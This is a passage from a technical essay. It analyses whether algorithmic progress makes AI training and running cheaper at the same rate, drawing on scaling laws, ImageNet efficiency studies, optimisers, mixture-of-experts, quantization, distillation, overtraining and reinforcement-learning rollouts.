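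A 13-fold gain over the same period gives a doubling time of 16 to 17 months. The gap was larger for EfficientNet-b1. It took 16 times fewer operations than ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, but ran only 5.7 times faster when Tan and Le tested both on one core of a server processor.

These tests don't change the doubling times in the table, but they do affect how many more AI researchers a stock of chips can run after each doubling, because that number depends on how quickly the chips do the work. Training gains may also shrink when converted from operations to time, but Hernandez and Brown did not time their training runs, so it isn't clear whether operation counts overstate training gains or runtime gains more.

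### Epoch AI's estimate for training

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated training efficiency in a different way. Instead of fixing one level of accuracy, they collected more than a hundred published ImageNet models and fitted an equation for how accuracy depends on compute, the amount of data and the year of publication. The doubling time follows from two of the fitted numbers:

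doubling time in years = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

Here α_compute measures how much accuracy improves with more compute, and α_year measures how much it improves with each year of research at constant compute. If a year of research helps as much as a large increase in compute, the doubling time is short. The central values of 0.154 and 0.159 give a doubling time of 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, which gave an average of 8.95 months and a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. That average is the 9-month figure behind the *r* of 1.4 for computer vision, and Tadepalli still used it in October 2026 as one of four estimates of efficiency progress.

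The interval includes both of OpenAI's figures, 16 months and 15 months. The data are therefore consistent with training efficiency growing at the same rate as runtime efficiency, much faster, or considerably more slowly. The equation also assumes a constant rate of progress, because there were too few models to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their central estimate is so much faster than OpenAI's. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Early networks could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms appear to matter less. They might have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard one, which makes the measured gain large. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the doubling time falls from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy (where only the network's best guess counts) to 0.7 months at 88%.

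That is a weakness of fixed targets, but it explains little of this gap. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was around 57%, and at 60% their model still gives 7.7 months, about half of OpenAI's figure.

Their other reason is that OpenAI's re-implementations of old networks benefited from modern software libraries, which would hide some of the progress. But OpenAI counted operations, and better libraries mainly make chips run faster without reducing the number of operations. The libraries could matter more for Erdil and Besiroglu's own data. Where they couldn't count a model's operations, they estimated its compute from training time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed. If better libraries raised the actual percentage over the years, some of the resulting speedup would appear in their estimates as a reduction in compute.

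The two studies also cover different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks found by architecture search, in which a program tries many designs, because they expected such networks to respond differently to more compute. This excluded EfficientNet, which supplied the last point in OpenAI's training series and one of its two runtime comparisons.

### Later figures for running

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI followed up with a runtime series for vision. In 2020, OpenAI promised to keep tracking efficiency records publicly, but its list covered only training, and a check for an index in January 2025 found that it had not been updated since June 2020.

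Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a public competition that ran until March 2020, recorded the costs of training and running models at a fixed 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The lowest training cost fell from $12.60 in September 2018 to $7.43 in March 2020. The best time to classify one photograph fell much faster, from 9.96 milliseconds in April 2018 (according to Wccftech's *Stanford DAWNBench v1 Results*) to 0.07 milliseconds in March 2020. Entrants could use any hardware, so these results mix better algorithms with better chips. They also compare the price of training with the speed of running. The competition recorded the price of running too, but by 2019 the leading entries' prices for classifying 10,000 photographs rounded down to $0.00.

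*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) has the longest record of how much compute vision networks use to run, covering 2012 to 2021. It mostly compares accuracy at a fixed amount of compute. AlexNet had 56.5% top-1 accuracy, and in 2019 EfficientNet-b1 reached 79.1% with about as much compute per photograph. The most accurate new networks usually needed a lot of compute, but within a couple of years a network that needed much less would match them. The paper doesn't convert this into a doubling time. The most accurate network of 2021 used about 730 times as much compute per photograph as AlexNet, so the compute needed for the best available accuracy rose greatly even as the compute needed for any fixed level of accuracy fell.

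Doubling times at higher accuracy can be calculated from the operation counts Tan and Le published for EfficientNet and its predecessors. Each row below starts with the earliest network in their comparison at roughly a given accuracy and ends with an EfficientNet that matched or beat it in May 2019.

| Top-1 accuracy | Earlier network | Published | Runtime gain by May 2019 | Doubling time (months) |
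| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76% | ResNet-50 | Dec 2015 | 10.5× | 12 |
| 79% | Inception-v3 | Dec 2015 | 8.1× | 14 |
| 80% | Inception-v4 | Feb 2016 | 13× | 11 |
| 81% | ResNeXt-101 | Nov 2016 | 18× | 7 |
| 83% | NASNet-A | July 2017 | 5.7× | 9 |

Most of these runtime gains are faster than the 15 months at AlexNet's level, and on average they are about as fast as Epoch AI's 9 months for training. Comparing the 9-month figure with ShuffleNet's 15 months may therefore make runtime progress look slower than it is, because only the runtime figure is tied to an easy target. But all five rows end with the same family of networks, whose designers searched specifically for high accuracy with few operations, so the rows amount to little more than one additional data point. Epoch AI's training estimate also leaves that family out.

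## Which technical advances make training cheaper, running cheaper, or both?

As with image-recognition networks, the cost of training a language model depends on how much data it reads and how much compute each piece of data takes. Only the compute per piece of data also affects the cost of running it.

### Two cost formulas

For a language model with N active parameters and D tokens of training text,

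training compute ≈ 6ND

running compute ≈ 2N per token

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights. A parameter is active if the model uses it to process a given token. In a "dense" model, all parameters are active for every token.

Both formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running a model takes two operations per parameter because the model multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. Training takes six because the backward calculation adds four more. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, explains that this calculation has to work out how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights.

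The formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. In a standard model, the fuller formula from Kaplan and colleagues implies that attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the compute, where n is the text's length in tokens and d is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token). At a width of 4,096, attention adds 2% for a text of 1,024 tokens but doubles the total at about 49,000 tokens. The short formulas therefore underestimate the compute for long documents and long chains of reasoning.

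### Gains at fixed performance

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, added two efficiency factors, written here as p and q:

loss = E + A/(pN)^α + B/(qD)^β

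E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments (this β is unrelated to the one in the growth equation). Raising p from 1 to 2 reduces error as much as doubling the number of parameters, and raising q from 1 to 2 reduces it as much as doubling the number of training tokens.

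If an advance raises p by a factor of z, the developer can reduce N by a factor of z without changing the loss. Both cost formulas contain N, so training and running both become z times cheaper. If an advance raises q by a factor of z instead, the developer can reduce the number of training tokens, D, by a factor of z. Training becomes z times cheaper, but the running cost stays the same because it doesn't depend on D. If p and q both rise by a factor of z, training becomes z² times cheaper and running becomes z times cheaper.

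The table applies this to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, with z equal to 2.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Running FLOP per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Parameters twice as efficient | 35 billion | 1.4 trillion | 40 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.7 × 10^11 |
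| Data twice as efficient | 70 billion | 0.7 trillion | 10 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Both | 35 billion | 0.7 trillion | 20 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 0.7 × 10^11 |

Let g_N be the growth rate of parameter efficiency and g_D the growth rate of data efficiency. Training efficiency grows at g_N + g_D, a split that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, also use. Runtime efficiency grows only at g_N, so

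rate ratio = g_N / (g_N + g_D)

If parameter efficiency doubles while data efficiency quadruples, training needs one-eighth as much compute and running needs half as much. Training efficiency has then doubled three times and runtime efficiency once, for a rate ratio of 1/3. At that ratio, a training *r* of 1.4 would correspond to a runtime *r* of only 0.47. For runtime *r* to reach 1, g_D could be at most (training *r* − 1) times g_N, or 0.4 times in this case. Advances of these kinds keep the rate ratio below 1 as long as data efficiency is improving.

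### Does a smaller model need less data?

Eth and Davidson reach a different result in a footnote about improvements that let a smaller model perform as well as a larger one. They reason that if a model can be Z times smaller, it will also need Z times less data, so training efficiency grows by a factor of Z² and runtime efficiency by a factor of only Z. If all progress were like this, training efficiency would grow twice as fast as runtime efficiency. Their assumption about data comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' finding, often called the Chinchilla rule, that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

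But the Chinchilla rule is about growing compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues found that to get the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of that compute. A developer with four times the compute should double both, and will get a better model. In the footnote, by contrast, the algorithm improves while performance stays the same.

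In the loss formula, loss depends only on the effective model size pN and the effective data qD, and training compute equals 6(pN)(qD)/(pq). Raising p or q therefore reduces the compute needed for every combination of pN and qD by the same factor, so the combination that reached a given loss with the least compute before still does. If only p improves, a developer aiming for the same loss should shrink the model and keep D the same.

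A developer who also halved the data, to keep 20 tokens per parameter, would get a worse model. In Volkova and colleagues' fit for the standard training method, β is about 0.38, so halving the data would raise the error due to limited data by 30%.

The Z² result holds only if data efficiency improves by the same factor as parameter efficiency. That would leave the best ratio of tokens to parameters unchanged, but real advances often change it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that the best ratio is lower when the training data are of higher quality, as expected if q had risen. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a shift in the other direction for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Its formulas imply that with 3 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute, the best such model uses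 1.6 times less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.6 times as much data.

The footnote is therefore too pessimistic about advances that only shrink the model, which have a rate ratio of 1. It also omits advances that only reduce the data needed, which have a rate ratio of 0. Elsewhere, Eth and Davidson apply the rule correctly to growing budgets. If training compute grows by a factor of Z, the best model size grows by only √Z, so the chips that trained the newest model can run more copies of it than before.

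### When memory speed limits running

A chip also needs time to fetch numbers from memory, which operation counts don't include. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every active parameter but does only two operations with each. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations and read roughly 3 × 10^12 bytes per second. At those rates, reading a 2-byte parameter takes about 330 times as long as calculating with it. Halving the operations would therefore make almost no difference to the speed unless it also reduced the amount of data read.

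The chip can spread this reading time over many conversations by serving them at once, because it reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. On the example chip, calculation would take as long as reading at about 330 simultaneous conversations. In training, calculation easily takes longer than reading, because the model processes whole texts at once instead of waiting for each new token. In the experiments by Volkova and colleagues, for example, the model processed about 520,000 tokens between weight updates. Operation counts are therefore a better guide to training speed than to running speed.

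The model avoids repeating earlier calculations by storing some numbers for each token in an attention cache, which it reads every time it writes a new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so serving more conversations at once doesn't reduce the reading needed for each one. The caches also take up memory, which limits how many conversations fit on the chip.

A company with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers could easily keep its chips busy with many conversations at once, so reading the parameters would matter less. But research tasks are long, which would make the caches large.

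The next table sorts the main advances by what they reduce.

| Advance | Operations in training | Operations in running | Memory reading in running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | Fewer | Same, or somewhat fewer | Same, or somewhat less |
| Newer optimisers | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Mixture-of-experts | Fewer | Fewer | Depends on the number of conversations |
| Cheaper attention | Fewer, for long texts | Fewer, for long texts | Usually less |
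| Quantization | Same | Same | Less |
| Speculative decoding | Same | Slightly more | Less |
| Smaller attention caches | About the same | About the same | Less |

### Better data and optimisers

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data improved training efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. This supports Epoch AI's suggestion that data accounts for most software progress.

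The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest dataset draws on far more of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which texts will improve a model. Filtering out useless text lets a model reach the same score with fewer training tokens, which raises q.

Some of the gain may also come from smaller models. Patel and Han think small models benefit most from good data because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. They also chose the best model size separately for each dataset, so N may have fallen along with D. If both fell by the same factor, running the model would take 3.5 times less compute (the square root of 12). However, the ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for high-quality data, which suggests that D fell by more than N and that the compute needed for running fell by a factor of less than 3.5.

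The gain may be smaller for leading models, which have more capacity. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite experiments with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. They consider this estimate highly uncertain.

An optimiser is the procedure that sets how much each weight changes after each batch of training text. AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each weight separately. Newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a table of numbers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains that they keep a few strong patterns from dominating the update. The optimiser is not used after training, so a better one affects running costs only if it allows a smaller model.

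Volkova and colleagues tested this directly in over 250 training runs, using models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Relative to AdamW, four newer optimisers had a data efficiency of 1.2 to 2.6 but a parameter efficiency of only 0.95 to 1.02. The gains are almost entirely in q, with a rate ratio of about zero.

The gains are smaller in practice because some newer optimisers take longer over each update. SOAP's factor of 2.6 fell to 1.4 when Volkova and colleagues measured training time instead of tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found a speedup of only 1.2 to 1.3 for SOAP. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a steady 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, but only with careful tuning. Muon's advantage fell below 1.1 at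 the largest model size under a cruder rule for adjusting its settings to the model's size.

### Mixture-of-experts and cheaper attention

A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into small networks called experts, and a selection step picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge while calculating with only a small part of its network at a time.

Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model scored slightly higher on average (45.5 against 44.0) but much lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). Because D was equal and N was 7.2 times smaller, training and running the mixture-of-experts model each took about a seventh as many operations. This is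 the case in which only p improves, with a rate ratio of 1.

Gundlach and colleagues use a lower estimate from the literature, a factor of about 2. The estimates may differ partly because the gain varies with the design and, according to Tian and colleagues, grows with training compute and the share of inactive experts.

The gain in actual running time also depends on how many conversations the chip serves at once. For a single conversation, the chip reads only the active parameters, but different tokens need different experts. If experts were assigned to tokens at random, 100 conversations would together need 96% of the experts for every round of new tokens. The chip would then read almost three times as many parameters as for the dense model. In short conversations, where caches hardly matter, the mixture-of-experts model would remain slower than the dense model on the example chip until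 it served around 1,000 conversations at once. Training batches are large enough to avoid this problem. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their operation counts can differ from actual running times.

More efficient attention also helps with both training and running, but not necessarily equally. Sparse attention compares each new token with only some of the earlier ones. If this cuts the attention work to a quarter in a standard model with a width of 4,096, total operations fall by a factor of 1.12 for texts of 8,192 tokens and 2.2 for texts of 131,072 tokens. Developers often train mostly on short texts and add the ability to handle long ones later, so running could gain much more than training.

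### Quantization, speculative decoding and smaller caches

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the time to read the parameters by a factor of four, but the number of operations stays the same. The rounding causes some loss of accuracy. Volkova and colleagues cite a scaling law for low-precision training in which this loss acts like a reduction in the number of parameters. Training can also use fewer bits, but it gains less from faster reading because calculation takes up more of its time.

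Some of the speedup from quantization requires new chips that calculate faster with low-precision numbers. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that an outside observer would count that part as hardware progress. That part of the speedup would not be available in a software intelligence explosion, where the chips stay the same.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts two drafted tokens and adds one of its own, it produces three tokens while reading its parameters once instead of three times. The total number of operations goes up, because the small model also has to run and the large model processes some drafted tokens that it rejects. Efficiency measured in FLOP would therefore fall slightly, even though the system generates text faster.

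Smaller attention caches store fewer numbers per token. Byrnes says an early method from 2019 made long texts practical but reduced performance, and that later methods recovered most of the loss. The dense model in the experiment by Tian and colleagues, for example, has 32 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, but they share 8 sets of stored numbers, so the cache is a quarter of its usual size. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 0.94 gigabytes instead of 3.8. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the model and 72 such conversations instead of 18, and the example chip would write about four times as many tokens per second.

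This gain hardly appears in operation counts, and Patel and Han note that their training measurements don't capture it either. But some uncounted gains do help training. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data, without changing the number of operations. According to Byrnes, it made some training setups three times as fast.

These techniques also make training more efficient when it requires the model to write text. In reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, a model writes long answers and learns from those that succeed. The larger the share of training compute that goes to writing these answers, the more a gain in runtime efficiency also improves training efficiency.

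### Do the differences cancel out?

Eth and Davidson expect the advances that favour training and those that favour running to roughly balance out. Let g_R be the growth rate from advances that only help running. The rate ratio is then

(g_N + g_R) / (g_N + g_D)

This equals 1 only if g_R equals g_D, meaning that running-only advances improve efficiency as fast as better data and optimisers do. Examples of both kinds of advance don't show that the two rates are equal.

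In Patel and Han's results, better data alone improved training efficiency by a factor of 12 from 2019 to 2025. But the newest data and the newest model design together improved it by a factor of only about 15 (1.57 per year), so data added a factor of about 4 on top of the better design. This suggests that if better data helped only by reducing the number of training tokens needed, running-only advances would have had to make running 4 to 12 times cheaper over the same six years to match it. The required gain would be smaller if better data also allowed smaller models, and larger to match the gains from optimisers.

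A gain of that size is plausible. Quantization can make reading the parameters four times faster, and smaller caches can save as much on long texts. The two gains don't multiply, because they apply to different kinds of reading, but together they could still cancel out much of the difference so far.

They are much less likely to keep doing so. Byrnes, who disclaims expertise in the subject, argues that such optimisations always reach a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than fully used and a parameter can't take up less than one bit. Quantization has at most two doublings left from 4 bits, whereas Forethought's model of an explosion allows for at least six tenfold gains, or about 20 doublings. Gains from better data may also run out because, as Patel and Han point out, developers can only filter a fixed stock of web text so far. But if running-only gains end first, the rate ratio will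 fall.

Distillation, which Eth and Davidson also list among the advances that make running cheaper, doesn't have the same limit. It trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which reduces N itself, and Byrnes considers it the main reason running a model of fixed quality has become so much cheaper. But it requires a better large model to imitate, and training that model takes compute.

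## Can cheaper training be turned into cheaper running, and the reverse?

A developer can convert a saving in training compute into a saving in runtime compute. If better data halve the compute needed to train a model, the developer can use the compute saved to train a smaller model for longer, and the smaller model will take less compute to run. Better data and optimisers improve training efficiency more than runtime efficiency, and conversions like this could narrow that gap.

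### Overtraining

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. The loss formula from the previous section, without its efficiency factors, shows what this costs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

A smaller model (lower N) has a larger second term, the error due to limited size. To keep the loss L unchanged, the developer has to reduce the third term, the error due to limited data, by the same amount, which takes more training tokens (higher D).

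*Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to data recovered from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' plots. The new coefficients are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a size error of 0.0815 and a data error of 0.0752.

Halving the model multiplies the size error by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, to 0.1037. The data error must then fall by a factor of 1.42, to 0.0530, which takes 1.42^(1/0.3658), or 2.6, times as many tokens. Training a model half the size on 2.6 times as many tokens takes 1.3 times as much compute. The table repeats the calculation for smaller models.

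| Parameters | Size error | Data error needed | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1× |
| 35 billion | 0.1037 | 0.0530 | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3× |
| 17.5 billion | 0.1320 | 0.0247 | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2× |
| 14 billion | 0.1426 | 0.0140 | 137 trillion | 9,800 | 20× |
| 8.75 billion | 0.1680 | Below zero | Impossible | – | – |

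The first halving of model size takes little extra training compute, but the second takes much more. A model one-eighth of Chinchilla's size could not match its loss with any amount of data, because the error from limited size alone would exceed Chinchilla's errors from limited size and limited data combined. Even with unlimited data, a model would need at least about 10.7 billion parameters to match Chinchilla, 6.5 times fewer than Chinchilla has. At other levels of loss, the limit is also roughly one-seventh of the compute-optimal size.

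Overtraining saves compute overall only if the developer uses the model enough. The half-size model takes an extra 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and saves 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so it breaks even after about 2.5 trillion tokens. If OpenAI's chips can produce ten trillion tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate, they could reach that number in about six hours.

These results are sensitive to the coefficients. With the original ones from Hoffmann and colleagues, quartering the model would take only 1.2 times the training compute, and cutting it to an eighth would take 3.5 times. But *Chinchilla Scaling* found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original coefficients also imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, a ratio their other two methods supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla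 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the original guidance on model size and data to be robust. The refitted coefficients are therefore the better guide, but the lower rows of the table are still a long extrapolation, because the models used to fit the formula were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

Developers already overtrain heavily. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma 7B, trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). By the refitted formula, Gemma 7B is about 3.5 times smaller than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, so further overtraining could at most halve the size needed for that loss.

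### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns to reproduce the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, whereas ordinary training shows a model only the token that actually came next in a text.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the cost into three parts. With the usual approximations for training and running, it is

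6 × N_student × D_student + 2 × N_teacher × D_student + 6 × N_teacher × D_teacher

The developer needs compute to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's training text, and to train the teacher. Suppose Chinchilla is the teacher for a model a quarter of its size, and the student trains on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, running the teacher takes 2.0 × 10^23, and training the teacher took 5.9 × 10^23. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size.

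Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If the developer needs only one student and has to train a teacher for it, ordinary training gives a better student for the same total compute. Distillation can save compute if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a certain amount of student training. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well. A better teacher may also produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it.

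An AI company that has just trained a leading model can use it as the teacher and treat the cost of training it as already spent. This makes distillation attractive in a software intelligence explosion, where each new model could teach a cheaper one. But an analyst who counts only the student's training compute will record a large gain in training efficiency that a developer starting from nothing could not reproduce, because that developer would also have to pay for the teacher.

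Distillation also doesn't remove the limit on overtraining. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data or compute, it can't give a model of a fixed size a lower loss than ordinary training can. Students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning may do better on particular tasks than their loss would lead us to expect. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also predicts that a model below some size can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however good its teacher.

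### The exchange rate

Distillation and overtraining are two of several ways to trade training compute against runtime compute. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that developers could cut the compute needed to run a model by at least a factor of ten, at the same performance, by using ten to a hundred times more compute in training.

For overtraining alone, their summary table gives one-fifth of the running compute for 16 times the training compute, close to the 20 times in the worked example. Their text also mentions a tenfold saving in running compute for a hundredfold increase in training compute, which is impossible under the refitted formula. The other technique behind their estimate is pruning, which repeatedly removes the least important weights and retrains the rest. In the largest image models they examined, pruning cut running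 compute tenfold for about five times the training compute. They doubt pruning would add much to overtraining, because both shrink the model.

A developer can also make the reverse trade by training a weaker model and having it attempt each problem many times, keeping the best answer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that this could cut training compute by a factor of ten while increasing running compute by a factor of 28. If a program can check the answers with little compute, as with some coding problems and formal proofs, the trade might extend to a thousandfold cut in training compute for a millionfold increase in running compute, but they had to extrapolate far beyond their data to get those figures.

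Later estimates are similar. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more running compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, about 14 times the 111,300 that the other models needed. The increase in running compute was probably less than 14-fold, because models with less training compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

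Repeated attempts also strengthen the case for overtraining. Roberts and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same training compute and the same running compute per question. An overtrained model with 37 million parameters could make 27 attempts at each question in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. At least one attempt was right for 49.9% of the questions. The best compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, could make only two attempts, and at least one was right for 27.3% of the questions. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the extra attempts are useful in practice only if something can pick out the right one.

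If the exchange were exactly one for one, developers would have a reason to split every training gain between training and running. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that a developer would then minimise total compute by using equal amounts for each. If it uses 10 units for each and a new algorithm makes training four times as efficient, it could use 2.5 units for training and 10 for running, for a total of 12.5. But doubling training compute to 5 units would halve running compute to 5, for a total of 10. Training and running would then each use half as much compute as before, even though the algorithm improved only training.

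A one-for-one trade between training and runtime efficiency would largely justify the substitution, at least for observed costs. But that rate is a simplification Epoch AI made for convenience, and it acknowledges that the known ways of making the trade may run out. With overtraining, each further cut in model size takes a larger increase in training compute.

### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

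A smaller model reduces the cost of each token, but an automated researcher has to finish tasks, and

compute per task = tokens per task × compute per token

*OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, compared two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The small one has 9 billion parameters. The large one has 397 billion but uses only 17 billion for each token, so it takes about twice as much compute per token. The small model wrote an average of 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% right, while the large one wrote 26,200 and got 67.5% right. Assuming two operations per token for each parameter used, the small model took 2.3 times as much compute per question as the large one and over seven times as much per correct answer.

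Even a token isn't a fixed unit of work, because models divide text differently. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a model with a lower list price than its closest rival cost 29% more per query, partly because it split the same input into about twice as many tokens.

Long reasoning improves a model's performance but raises its running costs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested one 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and the average answer length from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as other models on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) attributes a median of 94.7% of reasoning models' running costs to the reasoning itself.

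Long reasoning can improve training efficiency while reducing runtime efficiency. Without it, a developer would have needed a larger or better-trained model to reach the higher score, so it reduces the training compute needed for that score. But it may increase the compute needed to run the model. An analyst who looked only at training would see progress and miss any increase in runtime compute.

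Developers can then reduce the number of tokens again. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the token count alone overstates the saving.

### Running the model during training

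Reinforcement learning makes part of training depend on how efficiently the model runs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes several attempts at each task, a checker or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. Because the model keeps changing, it has to keep generating new attempts instead of reusing old ones.

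Generation takes up much of the time in each training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. In their own tests, it took 49%, or 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning.

Generation's share of the operations is much smaller. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes 6. A formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) puts the total at 10, which would make generation about a fifth of the calculation. The share is higher if the model learns from only some of its attempts. For example, if every attempt at a task gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task under the common methods, even though it has generated all the attempts.

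*SortedRL* (2026) attributes slow generation mainly to the memory bottleneck described in the previous section. Chips also sit idle until the longest attempts finish. Techniques that speed up running without reducing operations, such as smaller caches, can therefore save a lot of training time.

How much they save overall depends on reinforcement learning's share of total training compute, which has grown. Epoch AI says this share was still small when OpenAI developed its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that post-training its coding model had used more compute than pre-training the base model. In experiments with much smaller models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of training compute at 50 million parameters to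 28% at 680 million.

Suppose reinforcement learning takes half of all training time and generation takes 70% of that half. Doubling the speed of generation would then cut total training time by 17.5%, making training 1.2 times as fast, so one doubling of running speed would produce a little over a quarter of a doubling in training speed. If the gain came from halving the operations needed for generation, total training operations would fall by only 5%, assuming reinforcement learning also made up half of all training operations and generation a fifth of that half.

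Not every improvement in runtime efficiency carries over to training. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the system that generates attempts has to assign the same probabilities to tokens as the system that learns from them. Shortcuts that are harmless when serving customers, such as rounding numbers more coarsely, can distort training. The slowest attempts also matter more in training than in ordinary use, so raising the average speed may not help much.

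### How far conversion closes the gap

Better data and optimisers mostly improve training, so the question for the substitution is how much of their gain developers can move to running. Imagine a developer who keeps the loss and the training compute fixed while algorithms improve, and puts every saving into overtraining. Starting from a compute-optimal model, the worked example gives these results:

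| Total gain in training efficiency | Total runtime gain from overtraining | Runtime doublings per training doubling in this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3× | 2× | 2.6 |
| 5.2× | 4× | 0.5 |
| 20× | 5× | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | 6.5× | Approaches 0 |

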